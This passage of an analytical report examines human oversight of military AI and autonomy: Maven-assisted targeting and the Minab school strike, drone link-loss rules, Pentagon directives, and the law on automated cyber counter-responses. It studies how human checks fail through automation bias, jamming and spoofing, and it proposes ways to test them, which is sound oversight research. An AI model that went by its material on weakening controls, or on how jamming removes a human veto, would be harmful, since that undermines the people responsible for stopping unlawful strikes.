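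The commander of American forces in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. Nothing published contradicts him directly, but his statement does not show how much those people checked. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but the time spent on each cannot be worked out from that figure, because many people worked in parallel and much of the list predated the war. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely did what their makers programmed them to do, while the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

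CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* is more confident, concluding that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It bases this conclusion on the system's features, including a function for people to validate the AI's labels, but not on a test of how well people validate them. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) cites Pentagon figures, first published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software has probably improved since, but if the gap was real, analysts could have corrected many of its errors by looking for themselves, though not by merely clicking through its suggestions.

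The strike that has received the most attention hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab on the first day. It killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, but it had been walled off from the base and given a separate entrance years earlier, and the school had its own website.

Early accounts largely cleared the software of blame. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and others familiar with the campaign said the compound would have been on a target list that people had compiled over decades. Reviewers would have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but their information was outdated and gave them little reason to doubt it. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry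 Says*, a New York Times report carried by Oman Observer, reports that officials in the inquiry also thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, and nobody updated the entry. Each review counted as a human check, but the reviewers did not know about the changes. It remains unclear whether anyone used target vetting, an optional procedure that tests the intelligence behind a target.

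Bloomberg's later report on the Pentagon's internal investigation attributed a larger role to the software. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials said some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

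These accounts are more compatible than the headlines suggest. People put the school on the list, and the available reporting does not show that AI chose it, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* stresses. But automation bias can occur even when a machine gives no bad advice, because staff also rely on it when they take the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong. In this case, they seem to have relied on the machine for a check that its maker says it was never meant to do.

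The other conditions for a useful review were also poor. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports, from the same investigation, that work on target lists that had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts took minutes with Maven's help. No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the site. Those teams, whose job includes mapping where civilians are, would have been the most likely source of information from outside the target database. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes how the Pentagon set up a programme for this work in 2022 and the Trump administration ended it in 2025.

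Much of this comes from anonymous officials. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold its report at least until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. We also can't tell from one strike whether software made errors more frequent. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls a 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 American strike that killed ten civilians after a misidentification.

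An older case shows more directly that a commander can approve an attack with very little means of checking what the software found. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, most American surveillance was focused on his compound. Maven's image recognition detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor said that he and his two friends, who died, were farm workers on their way home. Shabibi (2026) recounts the case in *Maven's dawn* and notes that the US military rejected the claim of civilian harm.

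### Training, screens and time

Reviewers can probably do better than this. The evidence for particular remedies is thinner than their popularity suggests.

Horowitz and Kahn's results give some support to training. People with the most AI background followed the AI least, and each additional practice round that a participant got right was associated with a fall of about one percentage point in switching. But AI background was not randomly assigned, and people who know a lot about AI may differ in other ways. People with a middling AI background deferred most. If that pattern reflects the effect of learning, a one-day introduction could make a sceptical recruit more deferential. Crews probably need practice on cases in which the system is wrong, which the Patriot crews largely lacked.

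In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants switched their answers about 1.7 percentage points more often when the AI was described as extensively tested than when it was described as still in testing, so a warning label alone is unlikely to change reviewers' decisions much. Making reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's may help more. Participants did this and kept their answer 77% of the time, but the experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice first.

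Military Times reports that in the Iran campaign Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Maven, ranked targets and drafted a legal justification for each strike. A lawyer who is given a finished argument for a strike has to think of the objections herself. A better screen would show the date of the latest image and any evidence against striking the target. After Minab, Palantir added functions that search the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it, and Zee News reports that they have found some anomalies. No one can judge how well these functions work without knowing how many anomalies they missed, and staff may come to rely on them as they relied on the earlier version.

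There is a strong common-sense case for giving reviewers more time, and the rushed work before Minab supports it. In the experiment, participants switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but this result does not isolate the effect of three extra seconds. The harder rounds always came last, and they differed in how much of the aircraft was hidden as well as in the time allowed. More time also does not help a reviewer who has only the same seven-year-old image to look at.

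### Measuring the reviewer

An army could test whether its approval step works by planting errors. Airports test baggage screeners this way, inserting images of weapons into X-rays of harmless bags and counting how many the screeners notice. In an exercise, testers would mix targets known to be wrong into the software's proposals and record how many the reviewers refused. They would also record how many correct targets the reviewers refused, since otherwise a reviewer could score perfectly by rejecting everything.

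About 100 planted errors would be enough to estimate the catch rate to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. If one proposal in 20 contained a planted error, the exercise would need 2,000 proposals. Reviewers would have to work at the speed of a real campaign, with the same staffing and pressure from superiors, because a catch rate measured in calm conditions is weak evidence of the rate on the first night of a war. The planted errors should include the kinds that matter most, such as a proposal to strike a former base that is now a school, and some should be impossible to detect from the software's own data.

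The test should also give the same targets to people working without the software and, as a third result, measure the errors in the software's proposals before review. If reviewed proposals contain no fewer errors than unreviewed ones, approval is a formality. If people without the software catch errors that reviewers with it miss, the software is making reviewers less careful. The results might well justify an approval step for planned strikes but not for missile defence, where the reviewer in the first example had time to check three of 30 threats.

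Wartime records could then show whether the exercise was realistic. Shabibi's analysis of strikes in Somalia found no evidence that introducing Maven reduced civilian harm, but the number of American strikes that used its algorithms remains secret, so nobody outside the military can separate the software's effect from other changes in the campaign. The 13,000 figure for Iran is the number of targets struck. To judge the approval step, one would also need to know how many proposed targets the reviewers rejected, why, and how long their reviews took.

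## What a weapon should do when its command link fails

An operator can approve a strike or call it off only if her message reaches the weapon. A message to a drone 30 kilometres away usually travels by radio, and an enemy can jam the signal, imitate it or destroy the station that sends it. Designers therefore have to decide beforehand what the weapon will do when nobody can reach it. This link-loss behaviour is itself a delegated decision rule, and on a heavily jammed front it may determine how a large share of flights end.

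Much depends on how the software treats silence. If a person must approve each strike, silence means no. If a person only watches and can veto, silence means yes, so an enemy who jams the link removes the veto and leaves the weapon free to attack. (Nuclear planners faced a related choice about headquarters that stop answering, in predelegation and in the Soviet Perimeter system.)

### How a lost link appears to the software

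Software usually detects a lost link by the absence of expected messages. The operator's station might send a short message every second, and the software declares the link lost after several go missing. The cause may be jamming, a hill, a broken aerial, or an operator who has switched off her transmitter to hide her position. It may also be a missile that has destroyed the station, in which case the link will not come back. The missing messages look the same in every case, although a receiver that also measures background noise can often recognise jamming.

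Engineers have to choose how long the software waits after losing the signal before it treats the link as failed. If it waits a minute, a drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour covers 2.5 kilometres under rules that assume somebody can stop it. Waiting only three seconds cuts that distance to about 125 metres, but any large building that blocks the signal may then interrupt the mission.

Links can also fail in only one direction. If the operator loses the video but can still send commands, she can recall the drone but lacks the current picture she needs to approve a strike. If her commands fail while the video keeps arriving, she may see an attack that she can no longer stop.

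Spoofing sends the weapon false signals instead of cutting signals off. False satellite signals can shift the position that the software computes without setting off any alarm. Forging a command is harder, because the weapon can check each message against a secret key. But the key does not help if the enemy captures the station that holds it, and it does not prevent jamming. An army can therefore be fairly sure that any order its drone accepts is genuine without knowing whether the next one will get through.

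### Five link-loss behaviours

A reusable drone that loses its command link can fly home. This abandons the attack, so the enemy can turn the drone back just by jamming the link. The legal risk is small, though a drone with a live warhead can endanger the villages and friendly troops it passes over. If the enemy is also falsifying satellite signals, the drone may not find its way back. Many loitering munitions don't have enough battery power to return.

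Waiting suits short interruptions to the link. The drone circles until the link returns or the battery runs low, which gives air defences time to shoot it down and the target time to leave. The legal risk is that the drone acts on an outdated approval. A van that stood alone when the operator approved the strike may have a family beside it ten minutes later, so an approval should expire after a set time. The designers must still decide what the drone does when its battery is nearly empty.

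A munition that disarms makes its warhead safe and then lands or crashes. The army loses both the attack and the munition, and the enemy may recover the wreckage and study it. Disarming prevents any strike if the mechanism works, but a failure leaves an unexploded warhead on the ground where somebody may find it.

A fourth possibility is to finish only the attack that an operator has already approved. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the American company AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 munition could pursue a selected target after the connection failed, although operators mostly flew the munition themselves and gave up control only for the final dive. Few attacks are lost under this rule. Its legal weakness is that nobody can cancel the strike if civilians appear, even though the principle of precaution requires people to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. This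 weakness is more serious in a munition with eight minutes left to fly than in an ordinary homing missile, which has it for only a few seconds. The tracking software must also stay with the right object. If two vans cross at a junction and the software follows the wrong one, the munition has in effect changed targets, which it was not designed to do.

Finally, the weapon can search for new targets by itself. This lets the most attacks continue after the link fails, but it carries the most legal risk because a semi-autonomous weapon becomes an autonomous one. It may still be lawful, since a commander who could lawfully send a fully autonomous munition over an area could also lawfully send one that may become autonomous there. But she has to judge it on that basis before launch and treat link loss as likely. If she justified the launch on the grounds that an operator would check every target,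 that justification no longer holds once the link fails.

### One hundred missions

Suppose an army flies 100 missions. In 60, the link works throughout and the mission ends in an attack. In the other 40, the link fails. The operator has already approved a target in 16 of those, and the software keeps tracking it in 12. That leaves 28 missions without a usable approval. If the drones in those 28 missions wait, the link returns in time for a quarter of them, and the operator then directs the attack as usual. If they search on their own instead, 20 find something to attack.

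| Behaviour after link loss | Completed attacks | Attacks nobody could stop | Targets no person chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return or disarm | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Finish an approved attack, otherwise return | 72 | 12 | 0 |
| Finish an approved attack, otherwise wait | 79 | 12 | 0 |
| Finish an approved attack, otherwise search | 92 | 32 | 20 |

The most important choice is between the last two rows. Searching adds 13 attacks, but it means striking 20 targets that no person chose. In the earlier example of a munition looking for rocket launchers, about 40% of the matches in a large search area were civilian vehicles. At that rate, eight of the 20 strikes would hit civilians, and the army would gain only five correct attacks, completing 84 instead of 79. In the small search area, where about 3% of matches were false, it would gain about 12 and would probably hit no civilian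 vehicle. (These figures assume the other 79 attacks include no mistakes, which overstates the operators' accuracy.) A narrow operating envelope may therefore make searching defensible where a wide one would not, provided the commander has good reason to expect a target inside it.

The enemy also affects these figures. If heavier jamming cut the link in 90 missions instead of 40, and everything else stayed in proportion, the drones would choose 45 targets by themselves instead of 20, even though nobody in the army had decided to delegate more. This is a good reason to treat a weapon that searches for targets only after link loss as an autonomous weapon from the start, even if its crew controls it whenever the link works.

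### What the Pentagon required in 2012 and what it kept

The Department of Defense once had an explicit rule for semi-autonomous weapons carried on uncrewed platforms or integrated with them. Its 2012 directive required designers to ensure that, if communications were degraded or lost, such a system "does not autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an authorised operator had not previously selected.

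The rule let designers make the drone return, wait, disarm or finish an approved attack if the link failed. It prohibited only the search for new targets, though three senior officials could approve exceptions for weapons outside the standard categories. But the rule specified the event and the required result, so a tester could cut the link and check whether the drone complied.

The 2023 version omits the sentence, although several of the Department of Defense's other provisions cover much of what it said. A semi-autonomous weapon is still defined as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, with no exception for a broken link. The list of possible causes of failure still includes jamming, spoofing and degraded communications, and designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failure.

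A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time, area and other constraints must end it or get further input from an operator. If the link has failed, the weapon cannot get that input, so it must end the engagement. But this duty applies only when the weapon cannot stay within its constraints, and losing the link does not by itself put it outside them. An autonomous munition still within its time and area could continue.

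In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, points to some improvements in the new version. He notes that the old version limited engagements only in time, while the new one also limits them geographically, so the department cannot field autonomous weapons without both limits. He also reads it as clearly requiring senior review for any weapon with an autonomous mode, apart from exempted uses such as missile defence. A drone designed to search for targets on its own after losing its link has such a mode. On that reading, the old rule now mainly affects how a weapon is classified, and searching after link loss remains possible with high-level approval.

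The new wording is still harder to test against because it depends on whether designers intended the weapon to act autonomously in some mode. If a software fault makes a drone choose its own target whenever the signal drops, its designers did not intend that mode, so senior officials may never review the drone. The general rules on testing and failure would then have to cover the fault, and those now require "sufficient confidence" where the 2012 text required developers to "ensure" the result.

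Outsiders also cannot judge how strict the senior review is. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had been required to undergo it. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons.

The same Human Rights Watch analysis identified another deletion relevant to command links. The 2012 directive called for weapons robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", which would include an enemy taking over a drone's command channel. An official said the department removed the phrase for technical accuracy, because "control" raised questions about how it differed from "judgment". The deletion seems to have only a modest practical effect, because the 2023 text separately requires protection against unauthorised parties interfering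 with a weapon.

A less noticed change to the directive may matter more. The 2012 version exempted supervised autonomous weapons from senior review when they defended bases or vehicles with people in them. Scharre points out that this kept people close enough to shut a weapon down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version extends the exemption to supervised weapons that protect a base from a distance or defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. If the control link to a gun on an uncrewed boat 50 kilometres out fails, a supervisor on shore cannot cut the gun's power by hand, as a sailor standing beside it could. The directive contains no specific rule for a supervised weapon that has lost contact with its supervisor.

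The rewrite that President Trump ordered in June 2026 would be an easy occasion to restore the old lost-communications sentence.

### Evidence from Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have both jammed drones on a large scale, and both have looked for ways to keep attacking despite jamming. One way is to replace the drone's radio link with a glass fibre that unwinds behind it and carries video and commands. Radio jammers have no effect on the fibre, so the pilot can keep control until impact. The spool takes up weight that could have gone to explosives or batteries, and the length of the fibre limits the drone's range. The fibre can also snag on a tree or break, so the drone still needs a rule for what to do when its link fails.

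Terminal guidance lets a drone complete an attack if its command link fails near the target. The radio signal is often weakest there because the drone drops behind trees and buildings and the enemy places jammers close to what it wants to protect. The pilot marks a target while the signal is good, and software steers the drone through the last part of the flight. Used this way, terminal guidance finishes an approved attack, so its use is not evidence that a machine chose the target. Reports about "AI drones" often do not make this distinction clear.

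On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine used small quadcopters to strike airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups by hand on their screens, but each drone also had onboard software to adjust its path after losing the pilot's signal, identify and prioritise targets, and detonate on impact. The attack is well documented, and it is reasonable to infer from the drones' equipment that some completed their attacks without a pilot. This account does not establish how many did so, or whether any chose a target outside the operators' selection.

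Under the Pentagon's definitions, the drone's classification would depend on whether it stayed within the targets an operator had selected. If the operator selected a particular row of parked bombers, a drone that lost its signal and then picked the third aircraft instead of the second would still be within a specific target group. A drone that crossed the airfield and dived on a fuel truck would have selected its own target.

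The Russian V2U comes closer to a weapon designed to search alone. Ukrainian intelligence described it as an autonomous loitering munition, and Just Security dates its deployment to February 2025. It can operate where radio control is impossible and can reportedly perceive, select and attack targets without an operator. If so, it needs no command link at all, unlike a weapon that switches to autonomy only when its link fails.

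That description comes mainly from Ukraine's intelligence service, which has good reasons to understand the weapon correctly but also some reason to make it sound alarming. Investigators can identify the sensors and computer in a recovered drone, but it is much harder to tell from wreckage whether the software, a preset coordinate or a remote pilot chose what a particular drone hit. So the published evidence is stronger for the claim that Russia fielded a munition built to select its own targets than for any claim about how often or how accurately it did so.

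### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon attacked people depends on a similar inference. Some analysts call the Kargu-2 attacks in Libya autonomous because the drones apparently had no data link to an operator. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this.

When a drone attacks without a live data link, either a person or the drone's software may have chosen the target. An operator might have selected a convoy before the link failed, and the drone might then have pursued it. Someone might have entered coordinates in advance. Or the drone's image recognition might have found a vehicle that no person had picked out. These attacks would look the same to a survivor, but only the last would be an autonomous use of the drone under the Pentagon's definition.

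STM's denial also does not settle whether the Kargu-2 attacked autonomously. STM says a human operator carries out the strikes, but this describes how the company intends customers to use the drone and cannot establish what an armed force in Libya did with one. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, too. The drone's log, or credible testimony from the people who launched it, would be far better evidence than the analysts' inference or STM's description. Without such evidence, an autonomous attack by the Kargu-2 remains possible but unconfirmed.

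### When the signal comes back

A weapon that behaves correctly when its link fails can still become dangerous a few seconds later if it regains its full permissions too soon. Burak Oktenli describes this problem, called permission flapping, for the Modern War Institute. A munition may have lost its data link and satellite positioning while smoke and decoys fill its view. If a single good position fix or a brief return of the link restores its full permissions, it can attack while most of these problems remain.

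Oktenli adds that short bursts of interference can be cheaper than continuous jamming and harder to locate, so the enemy can exploit this at little risk to the jammer. A rule that permissions widen only with human authorisation would prevent it. A less strict design would widen them only after the data has been good for a minimum period.

A minimum period helps against random noise but much less against spoofing. Suppose noise gives a wrong position a one in ten chance of passing the software's check each second. If the seconds are independent, the position will pass five checks in a row about once in 100,000 tries. A spoofer, however, can send a consistent false position for as long as the check requires, so a longer period only makes him keep transmitting. To guard against spoofing, the weapon needs a second source of position data that the same transmitter can't affect, such as a camera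 that compares the ground below with a stored map.

When the command link returns, the weapon should require a new approval from the operator rather than revive the old one, because the scene may have changed during the gap. Attack orders should also expire within seconds, because interference can delay them. An order sent at noon might arrive at 12:04, after the operator has seen a school bus and changed her mind. Orders to stop should not expire, because they do little harm if they arrive late.

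### Better links or narrower permissions

An army that wants to lose fewer attacks to jamming can spend money on a better link instead of delegating more decisions to the weapon. It can use narrow-beam aerials, frequency-hopping radios, relay drones, satellites or fibre. In the example, suppose such equipment kept the link working in 80 missions instead of 60. If drones that lost the link finished attacks already approved and otherwise waited, the army would complete about 90 attacks, all on targets chosen by a person. It would complete 92 with the weaker link and drones that searched for targets themselves when it failed.

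Better links have drawbacks too. If the extra weight stopped one drone in ten from reaching its area, the 90 attacks would fall to about 81, barely more than the 79 the army had before. Relays give the enemy new targets. No link survives every attack, so a weapon with a hardened link still needs a link-loss behaviour, though it matters less often. For a munition that hunts vehicles near civilians, the best default looks like finishing a recently approved attack and otherwise waiting, with a safe ending when the battery runs low, unless tests show otherwise. An army that is losing ground may object that it cannot give up the 13 extra attacks. That argument is serious in a desert or over open sea, but weak where eight of the 20 strikes would hit civilians.

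To replace the invented numbers with real ones, armies would first need to record when links fail. If 30 of the 40 failures came after approval instead of 16, the cautious default would complete about 87 attacks and searching about 95, so searching would add only about eight. Data from the front would be better than data from a test range, because the result depends on where the enemy puts its jammers.

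Testers could then cut the link on purpose, at different distances and with similar vehicles near the target, and count how often the tracking software stays on the approved target. If it never switched to an unapproved one in about 300 cuts, testers could be 95% confident that it does so less than 1% of the time under similar conditions. To judge the option of letting the weapon search for a target, they could fly drones without warheads over areas with ordinary traffic and record everything the software would have attacked. They should use the same flights to compare a standard link with a hardened one, and count the missions that the heavier equipment prevents.

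Recovery needs a separate test. Oktenli notes in the Modern War Institute article that the Pentagon's testing manual already calls for electronic attack and degraded conditions in trials of autonomous systems, but does not yet include a standard measure of how a weapon's permissions change over time. He wants testers to plot those permissions while they jam and spoof the weapon, to see whether permissions shrink when they should, whether they come back too early, and whether pulsed interference can switch them on and off. Testing with continuous jamming alone would leave out recovery, which is the harder part.

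Results from one season may not hold in the next, because the enemy will change its jammers, so the Pentagon would have to keep collecting link and permission logs after it fields a weapon. The October audit of its AI projects gave some reason to doubt that it will.

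## When the law allows an automatic answer to a cyberattack

What a program may lawfully do by itself in response to a cyberattack depends first on whose computer it acts on. A drone that has lost its command link still has a physical target in front of its camera, but the program usually has only the address from which the data arrived, and the computer at that address may belong to somebody who knows nothing about the attack.

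### Inside and outside the defender's network

The network program from the earlier examples first blocks an attacking computer and, if that fails, sends commands to it.

Blocking takes place on the defender's own equipment and raises few questions of international law. The International Law Commission (2001), the United Nations body that codifies international law, calls unfriendly acts that breach no obligation "retorsion", such as limiting contacts with another state. Retorsion is lawful even if no one has done anything wrong first, so a program can drop connections, isolate infected laptops and cancel passwords in milliseconds without establishing who is behind an attack. Domestic law still applies, and a hospital whose software disconnects a scanner during an operation may be liable to the patient.

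The boundary between acting inside the defender's own systems and acting outside them is not always clear. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* (2025) lists tactics that include redirecting an attacker's traffic to servers the defender controls and putting digital watermarks in files so that defenders can trace them remotely. Redirecting traffic that has already reached the defender's equipment stays inside the defender's systems. But if a stolen document reports its location when the thief opens it, the defender has made the thief's computer act, even if only to send one message.

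Sending commands to the attacking computer is plainly action outside the defender's own network. If that computer is abroad and a government runs the program, the government may be violating another state's sovereignty, though states disagree about this. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations, treats sovereignty as a rule that such operations can breach, certainly when they cause physical damage. International lawyers wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, under the direction of Michael Schmitt, who also co-wrote *Out of the Loop*. The British attorney general rejected a separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations in 2018, but France held in 2019 that unauthorised penetration of French systems may violate its sovereignty.

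A command that closes one process on a foreign server may need no legal excuse on the British view, but it probably needs one on the French view. A government that fixes its rule in advance would be wise to plan for the stricter French view, because it can't know which country the next attacking computer will be in.

### Countermeasures

The excuse lawyers discuss most is the countermeasure, which only states can take. A bank whose software breaks into a foreign server can't rely on this excuse, although a state may employ a company to carry out a countermeasure on the state's behalf.

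A state may respond in this way only after another state has breached international law. A program that disables a computer for scanning the network probably acts too early, since scanning alone is unlikely to be a breach. The breach must also have been committed by the state's own organs, or by people acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. Software can compare malicious code with earlier samples and trace traffic back one step, but an order from a ministry to a hacker doesn't appear in that traffic. Software could establish responsibility in seconds only if people had done most of the investigation beforehand, for example by showing that a foreign military unit rents a certain server and nobody else uses it.

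A state that takes countermeasures by mistake has little defence, even if the mistake was reasonable. According to the International Law Commission, a state that takes countermeasures "acts at its peril" and may itself be responsible for a wrongful act if its assessment was incorrect. If an automatic rule takes the countermeasures, every error of attribution may therefore be a breach by the state that activated it.

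Some lawyers argue that a state can respond to a cyberattack without showing that another government was behind it. The *Tallinn Manual* holds that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for cyber operations that seriously harm another state's rights. Under this rule, a victim state could take countermeasures against a government that tolerated criminals without directing them. But several governments doubt that the duty is binding in cyberspace. Where it does apply, the victim has to show that the government knew about the operation and failed to act, which normally means telling that government about the server being used and waiting for it to respond.

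The response must also be proportionate, which the Commission defines as "commensurate with the injury suffered". Proportionality depends on the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake as well as the size of the loss. Two cases in the Commission's commentary show that calculating losses is of little help in judging it. In the 1970s France stopped an American airline from changing to a different aircraft in London on its way to Paris, and the United States planned to suspend Air France's flights to Los Angeles. Arbitrators accepted the harsher response, partly because of the principle at issue in international air transport. But when Czechoslovakia diverted the Danube after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project, the International Court of Justice found the response disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

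Software can measure lost hours and damaged files, but it can't do that sort of weighing. Its designers could avoid the need for it by making the response very small. If the rule applies only to attacks that have already shut down a hospital, and the response only closes the attacking process for ten minutes, a lawyer could approve the response as proportionate in advance. She would still have to consider what else the attacking computer does, because closing the wrong process on a server that also controls a water pump could do more harm than the original attack.

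Before taking countermeasures, the injured state must call on the responsible state to comply, notify it of the decision and offer to negotiate. These steps are meant to give the other government some opportunity to respond. Notice looks like the easiest condition for a machine to meet, since it can send an email in a fraction of a second, but an automatic message sent one second before the countermeasure would meet the requirement in form and do little to serve its purpose.

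An injured state may take "urgent countermeasures" that are necessary to preserve its rights. The Commission had in mind a state that would empty its foreign bank accounts if warned, and an attacker who would move to another server is a fair analogy. Read literally, the exception removes only the duty to notify and offer talks, not the duty to first demand that the other state stop. An American State Department legal adviser said in 2016 that a state must generally make that demand, while the British attorney general said in 2018 that prior notice is not always a legal obligation, especially where it would expose secret capabilities. A government that wants to rely on urgency might send a general demand during a continuing campaign, before making any individual reply.

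Software can meet the remaining conditions more easily. Countermeasures must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible, and must end once the responsible state has complied with its obligations. Engineers can leave out any command that wipes a disk and set the effects of the other commands to expire. The measures must also stay below the use of force, though a minority of the *Tallinn Manual* experts would have allowed limited force in response to a use of force that falls short of an armed attack.

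An alliance that runs one defensive program for all its members has a further legal problem, because the right to take countermeasures belongs to the injured state. The International Law Commission found too little state practice to settle whether other states may take them too. Estonia argued in 2019 that they may, and France rejected the idea the same year.

### One hundred attacks that seem to come from one state

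Most automatic replies would fail the attribution condition, and a hypothetical example shows why a good detector isn't enough to meet it. Suppose 100 attacks seem to come from state X, and 70 really do. A detector flags 95% of the true cases and 10% of the false ones, and the program replies against X after every flag. On average, it would make 66.5 correct replies and 3 wrong ones, so 4.3% of its replies would hit a state that didn't carry out the attack.

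Then other attackers start to imitate X. They reuse its known code, work during its office hours and leave comments in its language.

| Situation | Attacks really from X | Share of false cases flagged | Total replies | Wrong replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 70 of 100 | 10% | 69.5 | 3 (4.3%) |
| Others imitate X | 70 of 100 | 60% | 84.5 | 18 (21%) |
| Imitators also make most of the attacks | 30 of 100 | 60% | 70.5 | 42 (60%) |

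The detector recognises 95% of X's own attacks in every row, so a government that tested it only on X's past attacks would miss the change between rows. The last row is the most worrying in a crisis, because a third party that wants two states to fight has reason to imitate one of them often. Even without imitators, getting wrong replies below 1% would require a detector that flags only about 2% of the false cases.

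People also get attribution wrong. Nick Carr, who ran Microsoft's intelligence work on global cybercrime and ransomware, said that few organisations can do criminal attribution reliably and that people are "regularly and willingly wrong on pretty important incidents" (Coker 2026, *President Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*). But people can wait for more evidence. CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains* describes the theft of about $307 million in bitcoin from a Tokyo exchange in May 2024, which Japanese and American agencies publicly blamed on North Korean hackers that December. The agencies may have been confident months before they said so, but they are very unlikely to have been confident within seconds of the theft.

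The table also leaves out where the reply lands. Suppose 40% of the attacks X really made came through hijacked computers in other countries. In the first row, about 27 of the 66.5 correct replies would then act on a machine in a state that did nothing wrong. Together with the three misattributed replies, these make up 43% of all replies. A countermeasure excuses a breach only towards the responsible state. The Commission accepts that third parties may suffer incidentally, as when a company loses trade, but a reply that breaches an obligation owed to the third state remains unlawful towards that state. An attacker can therefore easily create a legal problem for a program that replies to the address an attack came from, by routing the attack through a neutral country's hospital.

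### Necessity

A state can plead necessity without establishing who attacked it. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) allow the plea only if the state's act is the sole way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The act also must not seriously impair an essential interest of the international community or of the states to which the state owes the obligation it would breach. According to the *Tallinn Manual*, necessity can justify a response to an attack by criminals or by someone unknown.

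That makes necessity attractive for an automatic rule, but the requirement that the response be the only way to prevent the harm limits it severely. If the defender can unplug the threatened machine or block the traffic, breaking into a foreign server isn't the only way. A program could check in seconds whether its own blocking has failed, but it couldn't easily check whether a telephone call to an internet provider would have worked.

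Engineers could settle part of this beforehand for a few systems. The operator of a dam might show that losing control of the gates would flood a town within ten minutes, and that no manual override can close them faster. Meeting the trigger condition would then establish the peril. The designers can't know what effect the response will have at the other end, because the attacking server might also run a foreign hospital's records. A state also loses the plea if it contributed to the danger, and a government that left a known flaw unfixed for two years might be found to have done so.

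### Self-defence

Article 51 of the UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence if it suffers an armed attack. Like the International Court of Justice, the *Tallinn Manual* judges whether an operation is an armed attack by its scale and effects. Most lawyers agree that a cyber operation that kills many people could qualify and that stealing files does not. Governments disagree about the cases in between. The United States has long held that any unlawful use of force can trigger the right of self-defence, while the Court limits that right to the gravest uses of force. France has said that considerable economic damage might be enough. States also disagree about self-defence against a group that acts without state control.

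A cyberattack that amounts to an armed attack is difficult to detect because it would be so rare. If one alert in a million is such an attack, even a detector that misclassifies only one harmless alert in 10,000 would raise about 100 false alarms for each true one. Engineers would also have almost no real examples to test the detector on.

A program could detect that a power station has gone offline, but it could not determine whether anyone has died or whether an enemy or a faulty update caused the outage. Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate, and the state must report it to the Security Council immediately. A false alarm is much more dangerous here than with a countermeasure, because a mistaken act of self-defence is an unlawful use of force and the other side may respond with force. I can't see a good case for delegating that decision to software, except perhaps for a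 response that stays inside the defender's own network, which doesn't need to be justified as self-defence.

### After an armed conflict has begun

Once two states are at war, neither has to identify a new breach of international law by the other before each operation. The question becomes whether the target is a military objective, rather than who attacked. Cyber operations that count as attacks must follow the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

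States disagree about which cyber operations count as attacks. The *Tallinn Manual* defines a cyber attack as an operation that its planners can reasonably expect to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. Most of its experts would include some loss of function, such as when restoring a system means replacing parts. France counts an operation that stops a system from providing its service, even temporarily. Israel has said that loss of function alone isn't enough. An automatic reply that freezes a civilian server for an hour could therefore be an attack under French doctrine but not under Israeli doctrine, and the people who set the automatic rule would have different duties under each.

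A delegated rule is easier to defend in wartime than in peacetime. Intelligence officers can compile a list of enemy command servers for lawyers to review, and the program then acts only against the servers on that list. Software can establish in seconds whether an address is on the list. But the list goes out of date, and an enemy unit may share a commercial data centre with a thousand civilian firms or rent space in a neutral country. The program also shouldn't decide whether a war has started.

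### American law on private hacking back

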